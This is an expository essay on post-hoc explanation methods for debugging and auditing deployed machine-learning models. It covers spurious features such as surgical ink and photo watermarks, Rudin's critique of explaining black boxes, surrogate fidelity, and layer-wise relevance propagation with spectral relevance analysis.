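# Post-hoc explanation for debugging and auditing models already in deployment

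## Checking a model one did not build

Post-hoc explanation is a family of methods for finding out what drives the outputs of a trained machine-learning model. The methods leave the model unchanged and produce a separate account of its behaviour, such as a photograph shaded to show which parts most influenced the output. Researchers disagree about what these accounts are good for. One argument in their favour is that people need them to check a model they did not build and cannot retrain or replace.

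A skin clinic is in this position when it buys software that takes a photograph of a mole and returns a score for the likelihood of melanoma. Such products are already on the market, and Miller, Stapelberg and colleagues (2025), in *Market-approved convolutional neural network tasked with classifying skin lesions*, studied how one performed across primary care clinics in Australia. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested whether the violet ink that surgeons draw on skin affected the results of a similar network, which was approved as a medical device in the European market. They used three sets of images with 130 lesions in each. According to Healio's news report on the study, *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images* (2019), the ink raised the network's melanoma scores for harmless moles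 and increased the rate of false alarms.

Ink has no bearing on whether a mole is cancerous, but it may predict the diagnosis in a collection of photographs because doctors tend to mark moles they already suspect. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, a later study, mentions the risk that the more suspicious-looking lesions are the ones outlined. An input feature that predicts the label in the data but has no bearing on the task is called a spurious feature. Winkler and her co-workers could test for ink because they had it in mind from the outset. A clinic without that suspicion has only the model's scores and a long list of things in each photograph that might have affected them.

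### Terms

A black box is a model whose computation a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because the owner keeps it secret. Commercial image classifiers are often black boxes for both reasons. An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow its computation directly. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) lists the types that the field recognises as interpretable: decision trees, sets of if-then rules and linear models, which add up weighted features.

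According to Guidotti's survey, an explanation should be understandable to people and an accurate proxy for the model. Researchers call the second property fidelity. It is easiest to measure for a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs. If a short rule list gives the same answer as the black box on 90 of 100 photographs, its fidelity on them is 90%. This doesn't measure whether either model is right about the moles, since the black box's output serves as the answer key. An explanation can be global, covering the whole model, or local, covering a single output. The shaded picture described above is a local explanation called a relevance map, which gives each part of an input a share of the credit for the output.

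Debugging a model means looking for faults in order to fix it, and the developer or a firm that builds on the model usually does this. An auditor examines a model against a stated standard and answers to others for the result. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under examination, an external auditor works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator or a journalist, is not paid by it.

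An audit's conclusion can depend on the standard it applies. The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a program that scores defendants in American courts for their risk of reoffending, had unequal false-positive rates for Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the program met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in either group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute to show how audits of the same data can reach conflicting conclusions when nobody has fixed the criterion in advance.

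### Justifying a decision and finding a fault

When a bank's model turns down a loan applicant, the applicant may ask why. The answer has to be true of that one decision, not just of most decisions, because the applicant will rely on it to contest the refusal or to change something before applying again. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite a report from NIST, the American standards institute, for the principle that an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output.

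Someone looking for a fault can use an explanation as a lead. If relevance maps heavily shade the ink in several photographs, the clinic can photograph harmless moles before and after a surgeon marks them and compare the scores. That comparison shows whether the ink affects the scores, and if the maps were misleading, the clinic has lost only an afternoon. The applicant at the bank usually has no comparable way to check what the bank tells her. Fault-finding can still go badly wrong, though, if a clinic sees nothing odd in a set of maps and stops looking while the fault is still there.

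A method could therefore be unsuitable for the applicant but still useful to the clinic. This defence of post-hoc explanation depends on separating the two purposes, which much of the literature treats as one. Guidotti and his co-authors, for example, cite both a citizen's right to an explanation and a company's need to validate its own products as reasons for the same methods.

### Clever Hans and the held-out test set

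The ink problem resembles a type of fault that researchers have named after Clever Hans, a horse that lived in Berlin in the early 1900s. Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, kept Hans and showed him to the public as an animal that could read, spell and calculate, giving his answers by tapping a hoof. A commission investigated the performances in 1904 and found no trickery, and some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour believed they showed real cognitive skill, as Beran (2012) recounts in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*.

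In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes holding up cards with numerals and having the horse tap the number. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the numeral, but in only 8% of the 49 trials in which nobody present knew it. In tests with large blinders, he was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually found the cue, a very slight upward jerk of the head that the questioner made unknowingly as the taps reached the right number.

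More questions from people who knew the answers would only have added to the horse's record of success. Developers have the same problem with a held-out test set, the data they keep out of training and use to score the finished model. The held-out photographs usually come from the same collection as the training photographs, so any spurious feature in one set is in the other too.

Let *y* be the correct label for a photograph, *r* the evidence that ought to decide it (the mole's shape and colour) and *s* the spurious feature (ink or no ink). Suppose every melanoma in the collection has ink beside it and no harmless mole does. Then *s* = *y* throughout, so a model that computes only *s* makes no errors, and neither does a model that classifies perfectly from *r*. The two models give the same output on every image that could be in the test set, so no score from that set can distinguish them,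 however many images it contains. Their outputs differ only on photographs where *s* and *y* disagree, such as a harmless mole with ink next to it.

In real collections, ink and diagnosis don't always agree. If they agree in 950 of 1,000 test photographs, the ink-only model scores 95%, which looks respectable, but gets the other 50 wrong. Anyone who scored those 50 separately would see the fault, but they would first have to think of sorting the photographs by ink.

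*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the research on such faults, traces spurious features to two origins. Some correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, appear against water more often than landbirds do, although a classifier should identify them by the bird itself. Other correlations come from how people gathered the data, as when a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the landbird pictures. Training does not rule out either kind, because the model receives only images and labels, not a definition of a waterbird. The model tends to rely on the spurious feature when that feature is easier to learn or less noisy than the relevant ones. If the test data contain the same feature, the model still scores well, and the problem is called a Clever Hans fault.

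### Levels of access

How far a checker can pursue such a fault depends on what the owner lets the checker see and do. The lowest level of access is to recorded outputs, the log of decisions the model has already made. New York City's Local Law 144, which requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, relies mainly on this level. Under the city's rules, the auditor works from historical data unless there is too little of it for a statistically significant result.

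Query access adds the ability to choose inputs and see the outputs, so a checker can test the model on cases that have not yet come up. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. White-box access also lets the checker inspect the model's weights and internal activations. Auditors call arrangements between these two grey-box access, such as seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs. The remaining kinds of access are access to the training data and the right to retrain the model.

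| Level of access | What it allows | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outputs | Analysis of past decisions | Vendor and deploying firm; auditors and regulators on request |
| Queries | Tests on chosen inputs | All of these; outside researchers and ordinary users if the product is open to the public |
| Weights and activations | Inspection of the computation itself | Vendor; some regulators; anyone, if the vendor publishes the weights |
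| Training data | A search for spurious features at their source | Vendor |
| Right to retrain | Repair by further training | Vendor |

The right-hand column draws in part on Vadlamani and colleagues. They assign white-box access to internal teams, grey-box access to trusted third-party auditors, either white-box or grey-box access to regulators, and query access only to outside researchers and users. Their scheme omits firms that buy a model and deploy it. Such a firm can normally query the model and use its own records, and any further access depends on the contract.

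The levels of access are not strictly ordered. An owner could show an auditor the training data but withhold the weights, and Casper and colleagues treat data, documentation and the findings of internal tests as a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. An auditor could not determine how the model behaves from training data alone. As Cen and Alur point out, the same data can yield many different models, depending on the architecture and the training settings, so only access to the trained model itself gives direct evidence about the system in use. They conclude that an auditor should at least be able to query the model, but Casper and colleagues think queries alone are not enough for a rigorous audit.

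### The argument in numbered form

The case for keeping post-hoc explanation as a tool for checkers runs as follows.

1. Some models in use cannot be replaced or retrained by the people who must check them.
2. Tests of a model's outputs leave some of its faults hidden.
3. Post-hoc explanation exposes some of these hidden faults.
4. It does so under the limited access that an auditor has, and with an owner whose interests may be opposed to the auditor's.
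5. The checker, or someone whom the checker can reach, can act on the finding.

Therefore these methods should be kept for this use, even if they are unfit to justify single decisions.

This argument is reconstructed from premises by different authors, some of whom accept one premise and reject another. In support of the first premise, Vadlamani and colleagues observe that corrections to a deployed model have to come quickly, which rules out full retraining. The first premise also matters most against critics such as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who wants models in high-stakes uses to be interpretable from the start.

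Casper and colleagues hold the second premise. They argue that query-based tests are unreliable for failures that typical test sets miss, and that test data can reinforce a bias already in the training data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* supports the third premise. It lists explanation methods among its four families of techniques for detecting spurious features, but adds that a person who knows the subject must judge which features are spurious. The word "these" makes the third premise demanding, because a fault that an ordinary output test would have caught does not count in the methods' favour.

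The fourth premise has the least support among these authors. Cen and Alur defend query access because it yields firm evidence without examining the model's internals, but their argument concerns tests of outputs and does not extend to explanations. Casper and colleagues nearly reject the premise, since they consider explanations based only on queries often unreliable. They also warn that a developer who knows an auditor's tests can adjust the model's behaviour on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw.

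A survey of spurious features treats detection as the step that makes repair possible, whether in the data, in the model, or at the moment of use. A clinic that cannot retrain its classifier can make repairs only at the moment of use. It does control how it takes its photographs, and Healio passed on advice to dermatologists to keep skin markings out of them.

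## Why not replace the black box?

The argument's first premise is that some people who must check a model, such as clinicians and auditors, can neither replace nor retrain it. Cynthia Rudin objects that this constraint results from other people's choices. If an interpretable model could do the same job, the checker faces a black box only because a developer built one or a buyer accepted it. Reversing that choice might then be better than developing tools to explain the black box.

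### Rudin's case

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses "explanation" mainly for surrogate models. She writes that such explanations "must be wrong", meaning that they differ from the original model on some inputs. A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and people could use it instead because they can understand it. In Rudin's example, a surrogate agrees with the black box 90% of the time, so a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Users can't tell which ones, so they have no good reason to trust the explanations or, Rudin adds, the black box.

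Even an explanation that closely matches a model's outputs can be unfaithful, because two models can reach the same answers from different features. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history alone. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin has studied, so a surrogate model that uses race could closely imitate the outputs while misrepresenting how the original model works. She thinks ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, and suggests calling such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

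Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models instead depends on their being accurate enough. She reports that for structured data (tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income), deep networks and other complex classifiers often do no better than logistic regression or short rule lists once analysts have prepared the data well. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from interpreting the models, finding problems in the data and processing it again. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on the contest data.

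She also offers a reason to expect such results elsewhere. A finite dataset usually allows many models with close to the best accuracy, which she calls the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for a person to follow. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. She grants that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images, where it is also harder to define what counts as interpretable. For images, she proposes a network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training images, such as the head of a typical blue jay. She writes that these networks have so far been about as accurate as the black boxes from which her colleagues derived them. That evidence comes from bird photographs and a few research models, so it doesn't show that a skin clinic could buy an equally good interpretable classifier.

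Rudin proposes a policy that would forbid black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Some critics agree with Rudin that post-hoc explanations are poor but would still keep many black boxes in use. In *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue that an explanation produced after the fact may not give the actual reasons for an output. It can leave doctors with "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the model works. It can also obstruct an inquiry into a mistake, especially when a product combines several black boxes and the investigator has to piece together a partial explanation of each. For most diagnosis and treatment, Babic and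 colleagues would accept a black box if it is more accurate, and they want regulators to rely more on clinical trials. They reserve interpretable models for decisions about fairness, such as which patients get scarce dialysis machines.

### Troubleshooting in Rudin's own text

Rudin objects to using explanations for debugging as well as for justifying decisions. She names high-stakes decisions and troubleshooting as the two main reasons for wanting an interpretable or explainable model, and thinks explanations serve both badly. She writes that an incomplete explanation may not help anyone find a flaw, and that the person looking for it now has two models to troubleshoot.

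She objects that relevance maps leave out too much. She shows two maps for a photograph of a Siberian husky, one giving the evidence that it shows a husky and the other the evidence that it shows a transverse flute, and they look almost the same. The maps show which part of the image the network uses but not how it uses it. An engineer who saw only the map for the correct label could easily conclude that the network was working properly.

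In the same paper, Rudin concedes in passing that explanations can expose at least some faults of the kind the debugging argument is about. Zech and co-workers had trained a network on chest x-rays and noticed that it was picking up the word "portable" in the images, which describes the x-ray equipment and not the patient's lungs. Rudin comments that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", though that is too strong as a general rule.

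### Who gets to choose

The main reply to Rudin is that her advice is for people who choose models, while an auditor has to work with a model someone else chose. Her proposed rules would bind organisations that sell or introduce black boxes. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) likewise urges people who build models for high-stakes decisions always to aim for an interpretable model as accurate as the black box. A regulator's examiner or a clinic with a licensed product can recommend a replacement, but the old model goes on scoring people until the owner provides one. Even if Rudin is right that an equally accurate interpretable model exists, the examiner still has to examine the one in use.

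The best evidence about who uses explanations supports only part of this reply. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people at roughly thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who had no explanation tools yet, and most of them struggled to work out why their models did badly on certain inputs. The other thirty or so described how their organisations used explanations. The most common users were machine-learning engineers, who checked their models before deployment. Of the eight uses the paper selected, five served engineers, and the others served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators.

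Debugging was thus the main use in practice, at least in 2019 and among these organisations. Most of them belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice in the field. But engineers who train a model can usually retrain it or try a rule list instead, so Rudin's advice applies to them directly. The closest case to inheriting a model someone else chose came from finance, where internal risk and legal teams have to review models that data scientists have built. The data scientists saw explanations as a way to test whether a model was sound on particular cases. But even these reviewers are colleagues of the people who built the model, and can object before it is deployed.

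The evidence is even thinner for outside auditors. Bhatt and colleagues mention regulators as possible users of explanations but report no case in which a regulator used one to find a fault. *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020), which describes a workshop for academics, industry experts, lawyers and policymakers, notes that little work had yet been done to get such groups talking to each other about these methods. The emphasis on technical users has continued. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that attribute an output to features of the input, as tools designed mainly for developers and data scientists, though this is a remark about earlier work rather than the result of a new survey. People do have to work with models that others chose, but it is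 not yet clear that many of them use explanations to do so.

Rudin's side can reply that an audit may end with a demand that the owner withdraw the model, and that for some decisions, it might be reason enough that nobody can follow the model. Tolerating black boxes may also reduce the pressure to build anything better. Rudin points out that companies profit from keeping a model secret and don't necessarily bear the consequences when a single prediction is wrong. If an auditor will approve a black box because its relevance maps look reasonable, its owner has one less reason to replace it.

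This objection is strong against using explanations to approve a model and much weaker against using them to find faults. An auditor who wants a model withdrawn has a better case if they can demonstrate a fault. Invoking Rudin's stricter rule requires showing that an equally accurate interpretable model exists, which normally means training one on data that outside auditors seldom have. A replacement would also need checking. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see a model's formula than when the model was a black box.

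### What a surrogate can hide

Using an explanation to approve a model is dangerous. For example, suppose an auditor can send loan applications to a bank's model but can't look inside it. She takes 1,000 past applications and fits a short rule list to imitate the model's answers. The list agrees with the model on 950 of them, a fidelity of 95%, and its rules concern income, debts and missed payments, all proper grounds for a decision.

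However, the black box rejects all self-employed applicants with a new account who applied on paper, even those with sound finances, because most such applications in the training data came from a branch with a run of fraud. Forty of the 1,000 applicants belong to this group. The rule list approves them all, so they account for forty of the fifty disagreements. Its fidelity is zero on these forty cases and about 99% on the other 960. An auditor who reads the rules and checks the overall fidelity will miss the fault.

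She hasn't simply been unlucky. Rudin describes a standard way to fit rule lists, which minimises the share of errors plus a penalty for length. For a surrogate, an error is a disagreement with the black box, so the quantity to minimise is

*D*/*n* + *λk*,

where *D* is the number of disagreements, *n* the number of cases, *k* the number of conditions in the list and *λ* the penalty for each condition. Let *λ* be 0.02. A rule that picks out the forty applicants needs three conditions (self-employed, new account, paper form), which add 0.06 to the total. It removes forty disagreements out of 1,000, which saves only 0.04. The fitting procedure therefore leaves the rule out. A smaller penalty would let it in, along with other rare exceptions, and the list would become harder to read. Short surrogates tend to omit faults that are rare and specific.

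### A lead and a proof

The auditor can still learn something from her poor surrogate. She has both models' outputs, so she can look for what the fifty applications on which they differ have in common. Forty come from self-employed people with new accounts who applied on paper, which gives her reason to suspect that applying on paper affects the decision. She then takes one of the refused applications, changes only "paper" to "online", and resubmits it. If the black box now approves it, that change made the difference in that case. This conclusion depends only on the black box's two outputs, so it holds however bad the rule list is.

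One such test proves that the fault exists. To find out how far it extends, the auditor would have to repeat the change on the other 39 applications and on new ones. She could learn about the fraud at the branch only from the bank's records. But the one test is enough for her to ask the bank a specific question.

The same reasoning applies to methods that explain one output at a time. Suppose a method names the most important field in each of ten refusals and is right about two. If the bank gave applicants these explanations as reasons, it would mislead eight of them. An auditor could instead test each explanation with an altered application and keep the two that are confirmed. If a share *p* of the explanations is correct, she needs on average 1/*p* tests to confirm one, or five in this example. Five tests take little work if each is a single query, but would take much more if each required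 new photographs of patients.

Testing can't confirm a fault that the explanations never point to, so a set of unremarkable explanations is weak evidence that a model is sound. Some leads would also turn up by chance, so a method has to do better than picking fields at random. With fifty fields and one real fault, a random pick is right one time in fifty.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong has less force against debugging and auditing, because it applies to an explanation offered as a stand-in for the whole model. A statement such as "Changing the form from paper to online reverses this refusal" describes a tiny part of what the model does, but it can be entirely true. Babic and colleagues also allow for this use, granting that researchers may draw testable hypotheses from many different approximations of a black box to improve a system. They oppose a rule that medical devices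 must come with explanations before they can go on sale. In the law-review article *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, Babic and Cohen likewise challenge the move to make explainability a moral or legal requirement.

### Defences written for other users

Several recent authors defend post-hoc explanation against these critics, though not always for debugging or auditing. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend its use by clinicians in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that explanations only approximate what a model does, but reply that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these also often fail to match how the experts reached their judgements. They cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists working with an AI system and its relevance maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions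 than the system alone. The radiologists with maps were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.

Hatherley and colleagues allow, however, that post-hoc explanations may not reliably detect a model's reliance on spurious correlations, as experiments by Adebayo and co-workers suggest. Their defence of the clinician can still hold, since a radiologist who overrules a wrong output has helped the patient whether or not she knows why the model erred. The concession weakens the debugging argument more, because that argument relies on explanations to find such correlations. Hatherley and colleagues also cite a result that is more useful to an auditor. Wang and Yin found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input, which helps in deciding what to test.

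Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, defends explanations as a source of scientific hypotheses. Oh distinguishes a natural phenomenon (*f*), the model's approximation of it (*h\**) and the explanation (*p\**), and asks what *p\** can teach scientists about *f*, whereas critics usually ask how well *p\** matches *h\**. In Oh's main example, Klein and co-workers studied pancreatic tissue from people with type 2 diabetes. Explanations of their models suggested that fat cells near the islets, the clusters of cells that produce insulin and other hormones, were worth examining. The researchers then measured the distances and tested the association statistically, controlling for age, sex and body mass, and found that islets in people with diabetes were closer to fat cells.

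As in the bank example, an explanation comes first and a test follows, but the tests concern different things. Klein's finding about fat cells would stand even if the explanations had misrepresented the model, because the researchers measured tissue. An auditor wants to know about *h\** itself, which she can query directly, often within seconds. However, Oh limits the defence to open, accessible models, which excludes the proprietary systems that many auditors have to deal with. Oh also cites a proof by Bilodeau and co-workers that widely used feature-attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Where that happens, the leads are useless, although Oh reports that methods tailored to a particular task can do much better.

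Ghassemi criticises the use of explanations in decisions about individual patients but supports it in audits. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) examine the view that AI must be explainable before medicine can use it. They describe how failures of explanation methods can cause problems in decisions about individual patients, and recommend rigorous validation of the models instead. In her 2020 talk, Ghassemi warned that explanations could lead doctors to rely too heavily on mistaken advice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute nevertheless says, in summarising her position, that explanations "can and should be used to audit and monitor" these systems. This is close to the conclusion of the debugging argument, but the institute presents it as a recommendation and describes no audit in which an explanation exposed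 a fault.

*Clinical deployment environments*, a paper on bringing machine learning into hospitals, takes a similar position. It recommends explanation methods to help developers troubleshoot models and auditors check them, but says these methods can't yet establish whether a particular model recommendation is correct. Unreliability remains a problem for both uses. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, lists instability and limited fidelity among the failings of post-hoc methods.

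Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, think the line between using explanations for single patients and using them more generally depends on the data. If a relevance map highlights a kidney, the doctor doesn't know whether the model has recognised a kidney or something else in the same place. If an explanation of a prediction from health records highlights body mass and glucose, the doctor can judge whether those make sense, and report the case if they don't. An auditor would have the same difficulty with images. She can change a glucose value and query the model again, but she has to guess which property of a highlighted patch to change. Leads from explanations are therefore easiest to test on structured data, where Rudin's case for replacing the black box is also strongest.

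## Relevance maps and the faults that test scores missed

Hypotheses drawn from explanations are hardest to test on images, but the best-known cases of an explanation method exposing a fault also involve images. Researchers computed relevance maps for classifiers with good test scores and found that the classifiers relied on watermarks, borders or printed text. These cases support using explanations for debugging only where an ordinary test would probably have missed the fault. They are stronger evidence if nobody planted the fault and if the people who found it had not built the model, since auditors seldom build the models they audit.

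### How layer-wise relevance propagation divides a score

Most of this work uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which computes relevance maps for neural networks and some other models. Each neuron in a network multiplies the activations (output values) of the neurons in the layer below by learned weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. The top layer gives a score for each class, such as "horse". LRP divides a class's score among the neurons that contributed to it, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and so on down to the pixels.

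Let *a*ᵢ be the activation of neuron *i*, and *w*ᵢⱼ the weight on its connection to neuron *j* in the layer above. The contribution of *i* to *j* is *z*ᵢⱼ = *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. If *j* has relevance *R*ⱼ, the relevance of *i* is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ,

where *k* runs over all the neurons that feed *j*. The fraction is the share of *j*'s input that came from *i*. Since the shares at each neuron add up to one, the total stays the same from layer to layer, and the relevances of all the pixels add up to the original score.

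Suppose a classifier's score of 5 for "horse" comes from two neurons. One responds to the shape of a horse and has activation 1 and weight 1, so it contributes 1. The other responds to a copyright tag and has activation 2 and weight 2, so it contributes 4. LRP divides the score in proportion to these contributions, so the shape neuron receives 1 and the tag neuron receives 4. One layer down, it divides the tag neuron's 4 among the pixels of the tag. If the first word of the tag supplied three quarters of that neuron's input, the word receives 3 and the rest of the tag receives 1. On the finished map, the tag has four times as much relevance as the horse.

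Relevance scores can become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If two neurons contribute 3 and −2.9 to a third, the total is 0.1, and a relevance of 5 turns into 150 for one neuron and −145 for the other. Variants of the rule prevent this by adding a small number to the denominator or by treating positive and negative contributions separately. Researchers often use several variants in one network, so a map depends partly on the analyst's choices. Preserving the total relevance also doesn't guarantee that the map is right, because giving every pixel an equal share would preserve it too.

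LRP needs the network's weights and the activations at every layer, which means white-box access. A clinic that can only send photographs to its vendor's classifier cannot run LRP.

### The horse classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs showing 20 classes of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture as a long list of numbers and applies a linear model to the list. The other was a deep network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on PASCAL pictures.

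The paper reports average precision, a measure of how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one. The Fisher vector classifier reached 80.45% on horses and the network 81.60%, so the scores gave no reason to distrust one more than the other. The network's relevance maps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some pictures the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the bottom left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. In both the training and test data, about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these pictures came from the same horse-themed website.

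The researchers then edited the tag out of a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. Across the test set, it recognised a much larger share of tagged horses than of untagged ones. These checks, like the resubmitted loan application, don't depend on the explanation being right.

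The tag explains only part of the classifier's success, since four fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. On many of those, the classifier relied on hurdles and other scenery from riding competitions, and on some it used the horse and rider. It recognised boats mainly by the water beneath them, and when the researchers gave it a shipwreck on dry land, it predicted an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect such a classifier to fail on pictures from outside the benchmark, but they tested it only on PASCAL pictures and edited versions of them.

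In hindsight, the scores contained a small hint. The Fisher vector classifier was 12 points behind the network on average across all 20 classes and 34 points behind on dogs, so its near-tie on horses looks suspiciously good. But the two were also level on chairs and sofas, where both scored poorly. Anyone following up every near-tie would have had several classes to investigate and no idea what to look for.

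Sorting the horse pictures by website and scoring each group would have revealed the fault with less work than a relevance map. The paper acknowledges that a very attentive person might have noticed the tags just by looking through the pictures, but reports that nobody did for almost a decade. This shows that nobody had a reason to look for tags until a relevance map supplied one. The paper goes too far in calling it clear evidence that studying a model's outputs "does not work".

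The fault was natural, as nobody had added the tags to mislead a classifier. But the researchers had trained the classifier themselves from a published recipe, unlike someone checking a model they had inherited. Several of them had also helped to develop LRP. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) later applied another explanation method to the PASCAL horse pictures, and it highlighted the watermark in one picture and the rider in another. The watermark was well known by then, so this result adds little evidence that explanations can reveal such a fault to someone who doesn't already know about it.

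### Two Atari games

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to networks that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. In *Video Pinball*, the network outscored human players, but the flippers had no relevance in its maps at any stage of the game. It controlled the ball entirely by nudging the table. It rolled the ball over a switch four times to earn an extra ball, then moved the ball to the other side of the table, where it could keep scoring indefinitely. The network stayed just within the game's limit on nudging, but a real pinball machine would have stopped the game after a few such shoves.

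Whether this is a fault depends on the standard. The network had to maximise the score and did so within the program's rules, and Lapuschkin and colleagues call its behaviour acceptable for an Atari game. The maps were also hardly necessary to discover it. A log of the network's button presses, which requires only the lowest level of access, would show that it played only by nudging. The researchers argue that an observer without maps would have to watch many more games to reach the same conclusion, but they don't report trying this.

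In *Breakout*, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers saved 200 versions of the network during training and repeated the training six times. Relevance grew first on the ball and then on the paddle. After about 40 rounds of training, it began to grow on the edges of the wall, where a good player digs a tunnel so that the ball can bounce around behind the bricks. An older method, sensitivity analysis, measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly, and it did not respond to the tunnel at all. But the network's developers had already seen it dig tunnels, so LRP traced how a known strategy developed.

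This network did have a real fault. Late in the game, it could lose a ball and fail to launch another, which stalled the game. The usual set-up hid the problem by making one button press in ten random, which eventually launched the ball. Anyone who turned off the random presses and watched would see the game stop. The Atari cases therefore support the debugging argument much less than the horse case does.

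### Comparing hundreds of maps

The horse tag was easy to see once someone looked at the right map. A fault that affects a few pictures in a class, or appears faintly in many, is easier to miss when a person looks at maps one by one. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to compare all the maps for a class at once.

SpRAy first computes a relevance map for every picture of the class. It then shrinks each map to a coarse grid, 20 by 20 in the paper, which makes maps of different shapes comparable and speeds up the later steps. Grids of 5 by 5 and 50 by 50 gave much the same results. Next, SpRAy groups maps that have relevance in similar places, and a person inspects the groups that stand apart from the rest.

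To group the maps, SpRAy links each one to the few most similar to it. Let *W* be a table with a 1 wherever two maps are linked and a 0 elsewhere, and let *D* be a diagonal table with the number of links each map has. The method computes the eigenvalues of *L* = *D* − *W*. The number of eigenvalues equal to zero is the number of groups with no links between them.

Suppose three of five maps show relevance on a horse and two show it on a tag. If each map is linked to all the others in its group and to none outside it, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2, 3 and 3. The two zeros followed by a jump indicate two groups. In real data, a few links usually cross between groups, so the second eigenvalue is slightly above zero, and the analyst looks for the jump. Lapuschkin and colleagues rescale *L* so that they can compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

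SpRAy found four groups among the Fisher vector classifier's relevance maps for horses. Relevance fell on the horse and rider in one group and on hurdles in another. In the other two it fell on the tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. When the researchers ran the same procedure on the photographs themselves, the tagged pictures did not form a separate group, because the photographs clustered by scene and colour. The failure of this simpler method is better evidence for the maps than the fact that nobody noticed the tags for a decade. But the researchers already knew about the tag from looking at single maps, so SpRAy only had to find it again.

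SpRAy picked out a small group of aeroplane maps from the deep network, which had looked sound on horses. These maps had relevance along the top and bottom borders. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had filled in the missing strips there by copying the pixels at the picture's edge outwards. Around an aeroplane, those pixels are usually plain blue sky. The researchers had previously looked through maps for all 20 classes and missed this pattern.

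To check the finding, they filled the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the aeroplane score the most, while a sky-blue strip lowered it only a little. In pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the aeroplane score, especially at the top and bottom. The network still recognised aeroplanes mainly by their bodies, so the fault was milder than the Fisher vector classifier's. The researchers warn that it might cause false alarms in a camera pointed at the sky, but they did not test this.

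Changing the filler and comparing the scores is a simple output test. The researchers who had written the filling step were best placed to think of it, but they did not suspect the filler until SpRAy showed them the group of maps. According to the debugging argument, explanations help in this way, by suggesting tests that were always possible. The episode is also a warning to auditors, because the first inspection of the maps had found nothing wrong with the aeroplane class.

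A person has to work out what the pictures in a SpRAy group share and decide whether the model's use of it is a fault. Hurdles stand next to horses at riding competitions, so a picture that shows both isn't a mistake in the data, and someone who wanted a show-jumping detector might be happy with a classifier that used the hurdles.

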